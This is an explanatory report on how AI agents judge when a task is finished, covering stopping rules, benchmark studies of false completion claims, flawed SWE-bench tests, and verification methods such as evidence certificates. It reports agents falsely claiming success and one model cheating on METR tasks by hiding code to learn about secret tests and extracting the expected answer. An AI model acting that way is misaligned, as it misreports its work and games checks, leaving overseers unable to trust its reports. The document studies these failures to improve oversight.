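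A program that runs an AI agent may record a job as done when the agent replies without requesting a tool. OpenHands, software for running coding agents, gives such a run the status "finished", which its developers define as having completed the current task. It also has a status for stuck runs, but a separate detector assigns it. If the agent sends a text reply with no tool request halfway through the task, the run therefore looks like a success in the log.

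A hard limit reliably stops the work because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. But like Clinton's deadline for Bosnia, it shows only that time has run out. The default limits in the products that Wang and colleagues checked range from 5 rounds to 500, and a default can't reflect how long a particular task needs.

A developer can also write a rule that stops the agent when the task reaches a certain state, such as when every field in a form is filled in. This avoids relying on the model's assessment, but each kind of task needs its own rule, and people often use agents for jobs they haven't worked out in that much detail.

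### Stopping too early and too late

Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, sort the ways agents fail into ten types, two of which concern stopping. They define each as a condition on the record of a run:

- **Premature termination**: the agent's last output does not satisfy the end conditions in its instructions.
- **Termination miss**: the agent has already produced its final answer, and the record shows more reasoning or tool calls after it.

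These conditions are precise enough for software to apply, usually with a language model judging whether the output meets the requirements. But the condition for premature termination is based on comparing the output with the text of the requirements. An agent told to run the tests and report the result could write "all tests pass" without running them, and its output might still pass. The condition for a termination miss can be too strict. An agent that gives its answer, checks it again and finds a mistake has technically missed its stopping point, even though the check was useful.

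*SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also lists stopping too early among 36 things that go wrong in agents' work, drawn from a review of 55 studies. The paper places it in both planning and execution. An agent might, for instance, leave the last step out of its plan, or plan the step and never get to it.

Diagnosing a failed run is hard even for software built to do it. Bi and colleagues took 303 successful runs, planted failures in them, and used their diagnostic tool to identify the type of failure in each. The right type was among the tool's answers in 42 to 46 per cent of runs, compared with 18 to 21 per cent for a language model that simply read the whole record. The tests used GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, which are now old, but the newer model did little better than the older one.

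### Progress reports from customer-service agents

A model that controls the end of its own loop needs to track the task's progress. Wang and colleagues tested this ability on τ²-bench, an existing benchmark in which an agent helps simulated customers with phone faults. They told the agent to end every message with one of four tags: still gathering information, ready to act, partly done, or completed. They worked out the correct tag by replaying the conversation and reading the state of the simulated phone before they looked at the model's tag.

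Eleven models ran the full set of phone tasks. Four mostly left the tag out. Several of the others reported accurately at the start and the end but badly in between. The results for four successive OpenAI models show how much this has changed:

| Model | Correct before acting | Correct partway through | Correct once the task was done |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
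| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |

Among the five models that did worst in the middle of a task, between 82 and 90 per cent of wrong tags named a stage the task had already passed. The other 10 to 18 per cent marked the task complete too soon, which is the dangerous error if a program stops when it reads the tag.

GPT-6 Astra had the opposite problem. Its reports partway through a task were always right, but after the fault was fixed, it still reported unfinished work more than half the time. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash showed a similar drop in accuracy at the end. This may be partly because the models were waiting for the customer to confirm the fix. Excluding tasks that end with a transfer to a human, Astra never reported completion at any of the 42 points where the phone was working but the customer hadn't yet confirmed it. The researchers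 detected confirmations by searching for words such as "fixed", and they warn that the pattern doesn't prove the model was being cautious. Still, the benchmark would count it as an error if a careful human clerk waited for the customer's confirmation before closing the case.

The figures for the two newest models in the table also depend on lenient scoring. These models often wrapped their replies in a data format that hid the tag from the program meant to read it. Under the strict rules, Astra scored zero at every stage, so a program that relied on the tags would have received nothing usable from it.

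Wang and colleagues then wrote 12 scenarios of their own, about scheduling and customer support, so that they could ask for a report at any point in a task. Partway through these tasks, the main problem was that models failed to report. They often left out the tag or called the next tool instead. Stating the true stage in the prompt barely helped, so the models' difficulty wasn't only in working out which stage they had reached.

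In these scenarios, false completion reports rose from 6.2 to 64.4 per cent across nine models when the researchers took away a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system, even though the task was just as unfinished as before. The experiment can't show why, but the models may have taken the question to be about their own share of the work, like the land commander at the port who had only the road to clear. Anyone who divides a job among several agents should probably expect this mistake and ask explicitly whether the whole job is done.

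In a last test, the researchers let agents run freely and compared two rules for ending the loop. One rule read the agent's progress tag, and the other ended the loop when the agent made no tool call. The task completion rate was 13 percentage points lower with the tag rule. Of those runs, 1.6 per cent ended on a false claim of completion and 22.7 per cent ended because the tag was missing. Under the tool-call rule, 45.5 per cent of runs stalled because the agent wrote a message when it should have acted, which handed the conversation to a user who had nothing to add. In these short scripted jobs, agents stopped more often because of a signalling error than because they wrongly believed they had finished.

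An agent's false belief that it has finished may matter more on harder tasks. τ²-bench has a mode with no customer, in which the model ends the job with a completion call. In one run in this mode, the model declared the task done although the phone's connection measured 27.5 megabits per second and the benchmark required at least 200. GPT-4.1 scored zero on 63 of the 114 tasks in this mode, and GPT-5.5 on 30. Wang and colleagues point out that a zero does not by itself prove a false claim, since an agent can also end a job it knows it has failed.

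### Reaching the goal and reporting it

Most benchmarks record only whether the agent succeeded. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, May 2026) scores reaching the goal separately from reporting it. It tests 20 models in simulated houses on 1,000 short tasks, such as finding a lamp and turning it on. The model sees one first-person image at a time and gets no message about whether an action worked. To earn full marks, it has to reach the goal and then end the episode with a correct report.

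Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal about equally often, in 40.4 and 39.9 per cent of episodes, but Doubao earned full marks in 37.1 per cent and InternVL in only 17.4 per cent. In about half of the episodes in which InternVL reached the goal, it then used up its remaining steps without reporting, mostly by walking around the house. A benchmark that required a correct report but gave a single score would have recorded these episodes simply as failures, and a developer might have spent months improving the model's navigation.

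Other models reported success too readily. Claude Sonnet 4 ended 69.9 per cent of all episodes with a false report, and GPT-5.4 ended 54.0 per cent that way. Chen and colleagues checked how much progress ten of the models had made when they falsely claimed success. In 65 to 88 per cent of these claims, depending on the model, the agent had not moved closer to the target or changed anything relevant to the task, and false claims near the goal were rare.

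The researchers offer two explanations and can't tell them apart. The model may misread the scene and conclude that the lamp is on, or it may report success to end the task when it has no better idea what to do. The difference matters to developers because better vision would help only with the first problem. The models could also have ended the task by reporting failure, so the second explanation doesn't fully explain why they claimed success.

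Chen and colleagues also tested the agents with feedback that told them when an object was out of reach or the way was blocked. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of reaching the goal then rose by 13.9 percentage points, and it reported nearly all of the extra successes correctly. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 points, but its full marks rose by less than one point. The feedback apparently made it less likely to claim success but did little to help it succeed.

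### False claims by robot-control agents

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in September. The agents wrote code to control a simulated two-armed robot in 25 tasks, such as stacking three bowls or opening a microwave. Each configuration (a model and the program that runs its loop) made three attempts at each task, or 75 in all. An agent could end an attempt with a completion call in which it claimed success or admitted failure. A hidden verifier then checked the physical result.

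GPT-6 Astra did best, succeeding in 73.3 per cent of its attempts. For the three leading configurations, the failed attempts ended as follows:

| Configuration | Failed attempts | Claimed success | Admitted failure | Made no claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's Codex CLI | 20 | 3 (15.0%) | 14 (70.0%) | 3 (15.0%) |
| Claude Opus 5 with the benchmark's own loop | 38 | 13 (34.2%) | 14 (36.8%) | 11 (28.9%) |
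| Claude Opus 5 with Anthropic's Claude Code | 41 | 11 (26.8%) | 12 (29.3%) | 18 (43.9%) |

Every attempt in the last column ended at a hard limit on tool calls or simulated time, so the percentages of false claims slightly understate the problem. When Opus 5 failed but made a claim before reaching a limit, the claim was false about half the time with either program. Claude Sonnet 5 made only one false success claim in 75 attempts, but it made only five claims of any kind.

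The hard limits on calls and time also ended some attempts after the task was complete but before the agent said it was finished. This happened in four of Opus 5's attempts. The effect of a limit also depends on what it counts. Agents that packed many movements into one program seldom reached the limit on tool calls, because a whole program counted as a single call. An agent that moved the arm one step at a time could use up its calls on the same work.

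Both benchmarks test embodied tasks, in which an agent has to perceive and change a physical scene, so their rates may not carry over to office or coding work. A coding agent can run its program and read the error message, while the agents in the simulated houses had to judge from pictures, with feedback deliberately withheld. False claims could therefore be less common in coding, though they might be more common in a job such as a literature review, where an agent gets no error message if it misses the most important paper.

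### What a completion claim is worth

The likelihood that a completion claim is true depends on how often the agent succeeds and how often it falsely claims to have finished.

Suppose an agent always claims success when it succeeds and also claims it in 30 per cent of its failures. If it completes 60 of 100 fairly easy tasks, it makes 60 true claims and, from its 40 failures, 12 false ones, so 83 per cent of its claims are true. If it completes 20 of 100 harder tasks, it makes 20 true claims and, from its 80 failures, 24 false ones, so only 45 per cent are true. The agent is no more likely than before to claim success when it fails, but a principal who learned to trust its claims on the easy tasks would now be wrong more often than right.

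In general, if *s* is the success rate and *f* is the share of failures that the agent claims as successes, the share of claims that are true is

*s* / (*s* + *f* × (1 − *s*))

For 95 per cent of its claims to be true, the agent could falsely claim to have finished about 8 per cent of the easy tasks it failed, but only 1.3 per cent of the hard ones. People tend to want help most with tasks at the edge of what an agent can do, where its claims are least reliable.

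The figures for the robot arm follow this pattern. Astra's success claims were true 95 per cent of the time, and Opus 5's about 73 per cent. Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded in 15 of its 75 attempts and falsely claimed success in 19 others, so at most 44 per cent of its success claims were true, which is almost exactly the percentage for the invented agent on its harder tasks.

Retrying increases the number of false claims. Suppose the principal reruns each hard task until the agent claims success, and each attempt is independent of the last. Every task is eventually marked complete, but still only 45 per cent of the claims are true. Out of 100 tasks, 45 get done, compared with 20 after a single attempt, but 55 carry a false claim, compared with 24, and the principal has no admitted failures left as a warning.

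### Written criteria and separate verifiers

The easiest remedy is to write down, before the agent starts, what has to be true at the end, as the planners did for the invented port. If the instruction is "Fix the customer's connection", the agent has to decide how fast is fast enough. If it is "A speed test on the customer's phone shows at least 200 megabits per second", the agent can measure the result and the principal can check it. Like military objectives, the criteria should describe the result rather than the activity.

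The model still has to apply the criteria, and it may mark an item as met without checking it. A list can also leave out something the principal cares about, such as keeping the customer's other phone connected. Written criteria help most when something other than the agent checks whether they are met.

A separate verifier, either a program or another model, can inspect the work before the loop ends. The verifier for the robot arm reads the exact positions of the objects from the simulator, so the agent's claims can't affect the result. Most real work has no such record. Software developers often use automated tests as the verifier, but the check is then only as good as the tests.

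A second language model is easier to set up, but it also makes mistakes. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) reports an experiment on synthetic data questions in which a critic model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was given the full record of each job and asked whether the agent could stop. It approved 56 of 288 jobs that contained a planted fault and refused to approve 18 of 36 that were sound. If those rates held for the invented agent's harder tasks, 68 per cent of the approved claims would be true, up from 45 per cent without the critic, but the critic would send back half of the finished work. A current model would probably do better. Two models may still miss the same errors, particularly if the second mostly reads the first one's account of its work.

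### Evidence certificates

Liu proposes letting the agent stop only if it submits a certificate that links every part of its answer to the tool results that support it. An ordinary program can check this certificate.

Suppose the question is how much a company sold in its northern region in March. The agent's certificate would give the total, identify the records it used and name the operation, in this case a sum. The checking program then goes through the certificate:

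1. Does the certificate belong to this task and this record of tool calls?
2. Does it answer every part of the question, with nothing extra that the task forbids?
3. Do the cited results exist, and did those tool calls really succeed?
4. Do they cover the northern region and March, and not some other region or month?
5. Does the task allow this operation, and does repeating it give the same total?

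If any check fails, the program keeps running and gives the agent the reason. The checks don't use a language model, so the same certificate always gets the same result.

Liu tested the method on 48 invented tasks of this kind, keeping 36 of them for the final measurement. Each task came in a sound version and in eight faulty ones:

- a completion signal with no answer behind it
- evidence about the wrong thing
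- an error hidden inside a tool call that appeared to succeed
- the wrong region or dates
- a missing part of the answer
- a figure altered after the agent had retrieved it
- a reference to a result that didn't exist
- an agent repeating itself when it could still have recovered

The certificates rejected all 288 faulty versions of the 36 tasks and accepted every sound one. The completion check from an existing agent system accepted 252 of the faulty ones, or seven in eight. When Liu switched off the step that repeats the calculation, all 36 altered figures passed.

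Liu chose faults that a completion check ought to catch and built the method to catch them, so a perfect score is less surprising than it sounds. A second study is more informative because agents could keep working after a refusal. When they started from unfinished work, they stopped too early in none of 66 runs with certificates, 40 of 66 with the existing system, and 18 of 66 with a critic model. Of the 132 runs with each method, including those that started from finished work, 97 ended with a supported answer with certificates, 92 with the existing system, and 64 with the critic. The certificates therefore prevented early stopping without blocking good work, but in about a quarter of runs the agent still failed to produce a supported answer within its budget. Compared with the existing system, certificates added about one turn and roughly a quarter of a cent to each run.

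The method works only if someone has written down the task's requirements correctly and the software records the tool results accurately. The certificate can't establish either. If the sales database is wrong, the agent can submit a flawless certificate for a wrong total. Liu says the certificate shows that the record supports the answer, not that the answer is true.

The approach also suits only work that a program can repeat, such as a sum. When the task requires a judgement, such as whether an essay is persuasive or a contract protects the client, an agent could still attach its evidence, but a person would have to read it.

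### Returning the decision to the principal

The agent can also hand in its work without closing the job. The principal then decides whether to accept the work, as the president does with a commander's report. In customer service, the newest models may already do something like this when they wait for the customer to confirm that the phone works.

This helps only if the principal can judge the result. A customer can see whether a phone connects, but someone who asked for a statistical analysis because they can't do statistics can't tell whether it is sound. The principal's time is also limited. An agent that asks for approval after every step leaves its principal with most of the work. In Wang and colleagues' last test, nearly half the runs under one stopping rule stalled because the agent had handed control back for no reason. A busy principal may also start to approve everything, which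 leaves the agent judging its own work again.

Zhou and colleagues found that existing methods for handling agents' errors rarely include a set way to escalate a problem when the first attempt to fix it fails. A developer could make the outcomes of runs fewer and clearer by requiring every run to end in one of four states: complete with evidence, blocked with a reason, failed, or out of budget. The program should never record a run as complete if it reached a hard limit or stopped responding.

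Checking every claim may take as much effort as doing the work, but the principal can check a random sample to estimate how many of the rest are true. With the invented agent on its harder tasks, a principal who checked 20 claims at random would expect to find about 11 of them false, and would know not to rely on the others. The sample has to come from the same kind of task, because a good record on easy tasks would not reveal the false claims on harder ones.

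## When an AI agent passes the test but has not done the task

Coding is the work a principal can most easily leave a program to check. Developers already write automated tests, which run software and compare what it does with what it should do, and a coding agent can rerun them after every change. "All tests pass" then becomes the terminal condition, which is easy to check and doesn't depend on the agent's own completion claim. But the principal wants software that works, and tests are an imperfect proxy for that because they can fail correct work and pass inadequate work.

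Researchers have most closely examined the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, a developer submitted a fix as a pull request (a proposed change to the project's code), and the project's maintainers merged it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the agent gets the problem report and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. Its patch must then pass two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The other should pass both before and after the patch, to show that it broke nothing else.

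Tests can wrongly reject good work and wrongly accept bad work, and the two kinds of error can cancel out in an agent's score. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and does 60 of them properly. The tests reject 10 per cent of the good work, which is 6 tasks, and accept 15 per cent of the bad work, which is also 6. The agent scores 54 + 6 = 60, which matches the number of tasks it did properly, although 12 of the 100 verdicts are wrong. Someone comparing models by their scores might never notice. But if the agent uses the same tests to decide when to stop, it will keep changing code that was already right on six tasks and stop too early on six others.

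### Tests that reject correct work

In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and they flagged 61.1 per cent for tests that might reject valid solutions, according to *Multi-step SWE* (2026). OpenAI kept 500 tasks that looked sound and published them as SWE-bench Verified, which became the standard measure of coding ability.

In February 2026 OpenAI audited that set too. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. OpenAI reported that at least 59.4 per cent of the 138 had tests that reject correct solutions.

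The 59.4 per cent applies only to the 138 problems audited, out of 500 in the benchmark. The auditors chose problems that a strong model had struggled with, which are more likely to have bad tests. They found 82 flawed problems, about 16 per cent of the benchmark, and did not check the other 362. OpenAI also words the finding in two ways. Further down the same post, the 59.4 per cent covers problems with material issues in the tests "and/or problem description", including a few that fitted neither of its main categories. Even so, 16 per cent is well above the 5 to 10 per cent that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated for all kinds of flaw.

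OpenAI found that 35.5 per cent of the audited problems had overly specific tests, which can reject a correct fix. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the original developer wrote a new function called get_annotation. The tests import that function by name, but the problem report never mentions it, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails before the tests run. In another 18.8 per cent of the problems, the tests covered work that was missing from the description given to the agent. For example, one task from the mathematics library SymPy comes from a pull request that fixed three problems, but the agent receives the description of only one.

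Some models passed such tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them needed a parameter called edit_only, which the task description doesn't specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. Passing a task like that is evidence that the model saw the answer in training.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the newer benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two separate ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher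 made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers judged each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent. Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so the estimate excludes any flaws the filter missed.

OpenAI ran every stage itself, and no one independently checked the result. It also has an interest in the answer, because a broken test excuses a model that failed it, although the company did have to admit that its own advice had been wrong. Later work on the same tasks makes the figure plausible. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes an automated audit that flagged 387 of the 731 tasks for revision. After engineers revised them, a further round still flagged 200. These audits don't confirm the 30 per cent, because they used other criteria and flagging a task doesn't establish that it is broken. *Spec-Test Coverage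 Gap* (2026) mentions a smaller effort that started from 119 publicly reported problem tasks and revised 102, 75 of them because the tests were too narrow.

The July estimate was that 30 per cent of the tasks were broken, yet the best score was already 80.3 per cent. If every broken task were impossible to pass honestly, no honest model could score above 70 per cent. Part of the explanation is that "broken" includes tests that are too lenient, which the engineers picked as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark. A model may also guess what a strict test requires, and some models looked up the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

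The best evidence that tests reject correct work comes from a different set of tasks, SWE-Gym, which developers use to train coding agents. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) used two AI models to look for faulty tests, and counted a test as too strict only if it rejected an alternative fix when run. Tests for 1,091 of 2,265 tasks, nearly half, were judged too strict, though in 128 of those cases only one of the two models upheld the verdict. An agent that trains on such a task learns to treat a correct fix as a failure.

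### Tests that accept inadequate work

A developer usually writes tests to check one particular change, and has no reason to think of every wrong way to make it. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes two resulting weaknesses. Sometimes no test runs the part of the code that the patch affects, and sometimes a test runs it but checks only something superficial, such as whether a function returns a list, and not what the list contains. The researchers wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then wrote new tests to catch them. According to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, about 20 per cent of the accepted patches from the 30 best entries on SWE-bench Verified failed the stronger tests, and all 30 entries changed rank.

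An agent can also fail by doing too much. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined patches that passed all the developers' tests. Of the patches that were certainly wrong, 36.4 per cent were wrong because the agent had added extra changes in behaviour to the fix.

Other kinds of agent work have the same problem. *Veritas* (2026) reports an audit of the official checkers in several benchmarks, including τ²-bench, the source of the phone-support tasks. Of 146 τ²-bench tasks, 33 had a checker that accepted a nearly correct but wrong result. On another 24, an agent that did nothing would pass the database comparison, which is a large part of the check. A second benchmark, MCP-Atlas, uses a language model as the judge, which changed its verdict on 72 of its 500 tasks when given the same input again.

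Another difficulty in everyday use is that the agent often writes the tests as well as the code. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, 2026) examined 86,156 changes to test files in pull requests by five coding agents and found that 80.2 per cent had only weak checks of the result or no explicit check. Such a test runs the code and passes unless something crashes. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at agents' fixes for slow software and found that most of the tests merged with them also pass on the unfixed code, so those tests can't show that anything got faster. A project that counts its test files therefore has much the same problem as the officials who counted Afghan soldiers.

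### Code that passes and code that maintainers would merge

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared test results with a person's judgement of the same code. In the first study, the small *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, and 38 per cent of its attempts passed the tests the human developers had written. METR's staff then read 15 of the submissions. None was ready to merge, though four had passed every test. The staff guessed that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of those four, on tasks that had taken the original developers 1.3 hours. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't properly do what the task asked.

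For the second study, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models, covering 95 problems, without being told who had written them. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and would have accepted only 68 per cent of them, although the projects had merged them all years before.

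That last number means that the standard itself is noisy. METR corrected for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34 per cent of the time gets 50 per cent. The models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests after this correction, and about 35 points lower without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

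Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. A user who wants the bug gone may not care about style, but the maintainers do, because they will have to work with the code for years. Whether the patches that worked were "done" depends on which of the two the agent was working for.

The comparison put the agents at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt, while a human developer gets comments and tries again. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of meeting the standard. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may well do better. However, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made their review more lenient than usual.

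METR assumed that no maintainer would have merged a patch that the tests rejected. In a side check of 27 problems, it found only one in which the tests had rejected a valid patch. This finding and OpenAI's audit from the month before can both be right, though they seem to conflict. OpenAI checked whether tests could reject correct work on the problems where models failed most, while METR checked whether tests had rejected valid patches in a small, non-random sample. Neither result gives a reliable rate for the whole benchmark.

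Being merged doesn't reliably show that an agent's code is good either. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) reached this conclusion after analysing 1,210 bug fixes by agents that projects had merged. Some projects merge agents' work with little or no human review, and in those cases a merge adds little evidence beyond the test results.

### One model and three time horizons

In the examples so far, the agents made honest attempts that a test misjudged. An agent can also exploit the test itself. METR encountered this in June 2026, when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR estimates it from a suite of software tasks of different lengths.

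METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent program. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon then depended almost entirely on what METR did with such attempts:

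| Treatment of the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, for the same model and the same runs. The White House and the auditors similarly reached different totals for Iraq's benchmarks by applying different rules to much the same facts.

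METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. If cheating counts as failure, a model that could have done the task honestly gets no credit for it, and the result depends on how much of the cheating METR detected. If cheating counts as success, the model gets credit for work it never did, and the estimate falls far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The remaining data rule out so little that the upper limit is 11,400 hours, nearly six years of full-time work. METR adds that the prompt and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

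METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. OpenAI also had the right to review the post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

A principal would naturally choose the first row, because someone who asks for a working program and gets a leaked answer key has received nothing useful. But that row may be too reassuring for someone worried about what the model could do if it tried.

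### Research without a test

Much valuable work has no test for an agent to cheat on. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how well agents do such work, using what they call a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the main question of a good research paper that is not yet public, then ask the researchers who wrote the paper to grade the result. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on that question.

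They took one question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The first was whether you can break a language model's personality down into separate traits and control them by adjusting the model's internal weights. The second was how to build an alarm that sounds when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, and rented processors for experiments.

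The agents handled the engineering without human help, except for one bug in the software that ran them. They repaired broken machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, although most of the colleagues Kirgis and his co-authors surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The original authors still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

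Each agent could send its draft to a second AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance. One agent nevertheless declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When the agents first handed in their work, they accurately reported that it fell below the standard and listed what they would do with more time. They got another day, but the papers still failed.

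The agents had been told to produce a paper and had no option to report that they had found nothing worth publishing. When its first ideas for an alarm failed, the second agent wrote a paper arguing that no alarm of the required kind could work. This met the literal instruction, but the agent's evidence could not support the finding. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that the missing option contributed, though a human researcher with so much time left might have tried something else.

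They repeated the second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and a program that restarted the agent whenever it stopped with budget left. This agent spent its full $3,000 in just over two days and made mostly the same mistakes. The restarts solved the problem of stopping early but didn't improve the agent's judgement of what was worth doing.

### What expert review adds and what it costs

Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper on the alarm, saw that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no signal could work, which he called "a huge leap". He also knew the earlier research well enough to see how little the paper added to it. Checking that the code ran or that the tables matched the data would not have revealed either fault.

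The AI reviewer noticed many of the same problems as the experts. It objected, for example, that failing with six hand-designed measures doesn't prove that none would work. But it listed the serious faults among many small ones, whereas the experts knew which objections were serious enough to reject the paper. The agents responded to the AI reviewer by adding caveats and narrowing their claims until the papers were honest but uninteresting. These results don't show that the AI reviewer could replace the experts even for pass-or-fail decisions, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have had the same record.

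Such grading takes an expert days per paper, so there were only two papers. The graders also knew that an AI had written them, and might have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues add that some of their team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which could have biased how they designed and interpreted the study. They have published the reviews so that others can check them. Ordinary peer review avoids some of these biases but is inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

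Two papers and two graders are too few to show how often agents fail at research of this kind. But the scores were so low, and the criticisms so specific, that even a more lenient reviewer would probably have rejected both papers.

### Whether more detailed criteria would have helped

In coding tasks, this can often be fixed. The pylint problem would disappear if the description gave the function's name. *Multi-step SWE* describes a more general remedy, in which the tests use only the documented interface, such as a program's commands or file formats, so the agent can organise the internal code in any way. The agent gets some public checks to confirm that it has understood the instructions, and hidden checks determine the result.

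Adding detail to a task description is harder than it sounds. Auditors of SWE-Gym tried to repair faulty tasks by stating the missing requirement without giving away the solution, but only 184 of 588 attempts passed their checks.

The research agents already had quite detailed criteria, including the conference's review form, a page limit, and rules about how long to explore before settling on an idea. The question about personality traits also listed three things the paper had to contain. But the agents broke several of the rules that were easiest to check. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, and one agent stopped exploring after five hours although it had planned about 42.

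A stricter list of criteria might have caught a few of the faults. The authors could have required real data instead of examples that the agent had made up or picked by hand, and a program could have enforced the page limit. But they would have had to foresee the agent's shortcuts, and adding more detail would have meant doing more of the research for it, when they had deliberately avoided hinting at promising approaches. Extra criteria help when the principal knows what is missing and forgot to say so, but in research the principal often has to see some bad answers to learn what would count as an answer.

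A brief check partway through might have helped more than a longer list. The agent working on the alarm tried and dropped six approaches in its first fourteen hours, mostly because of small artificial experiments, and never changed direction in the days that followed. A researcher who read its notes on the second morning could have told it that those experiments were too weak to rule anything out.
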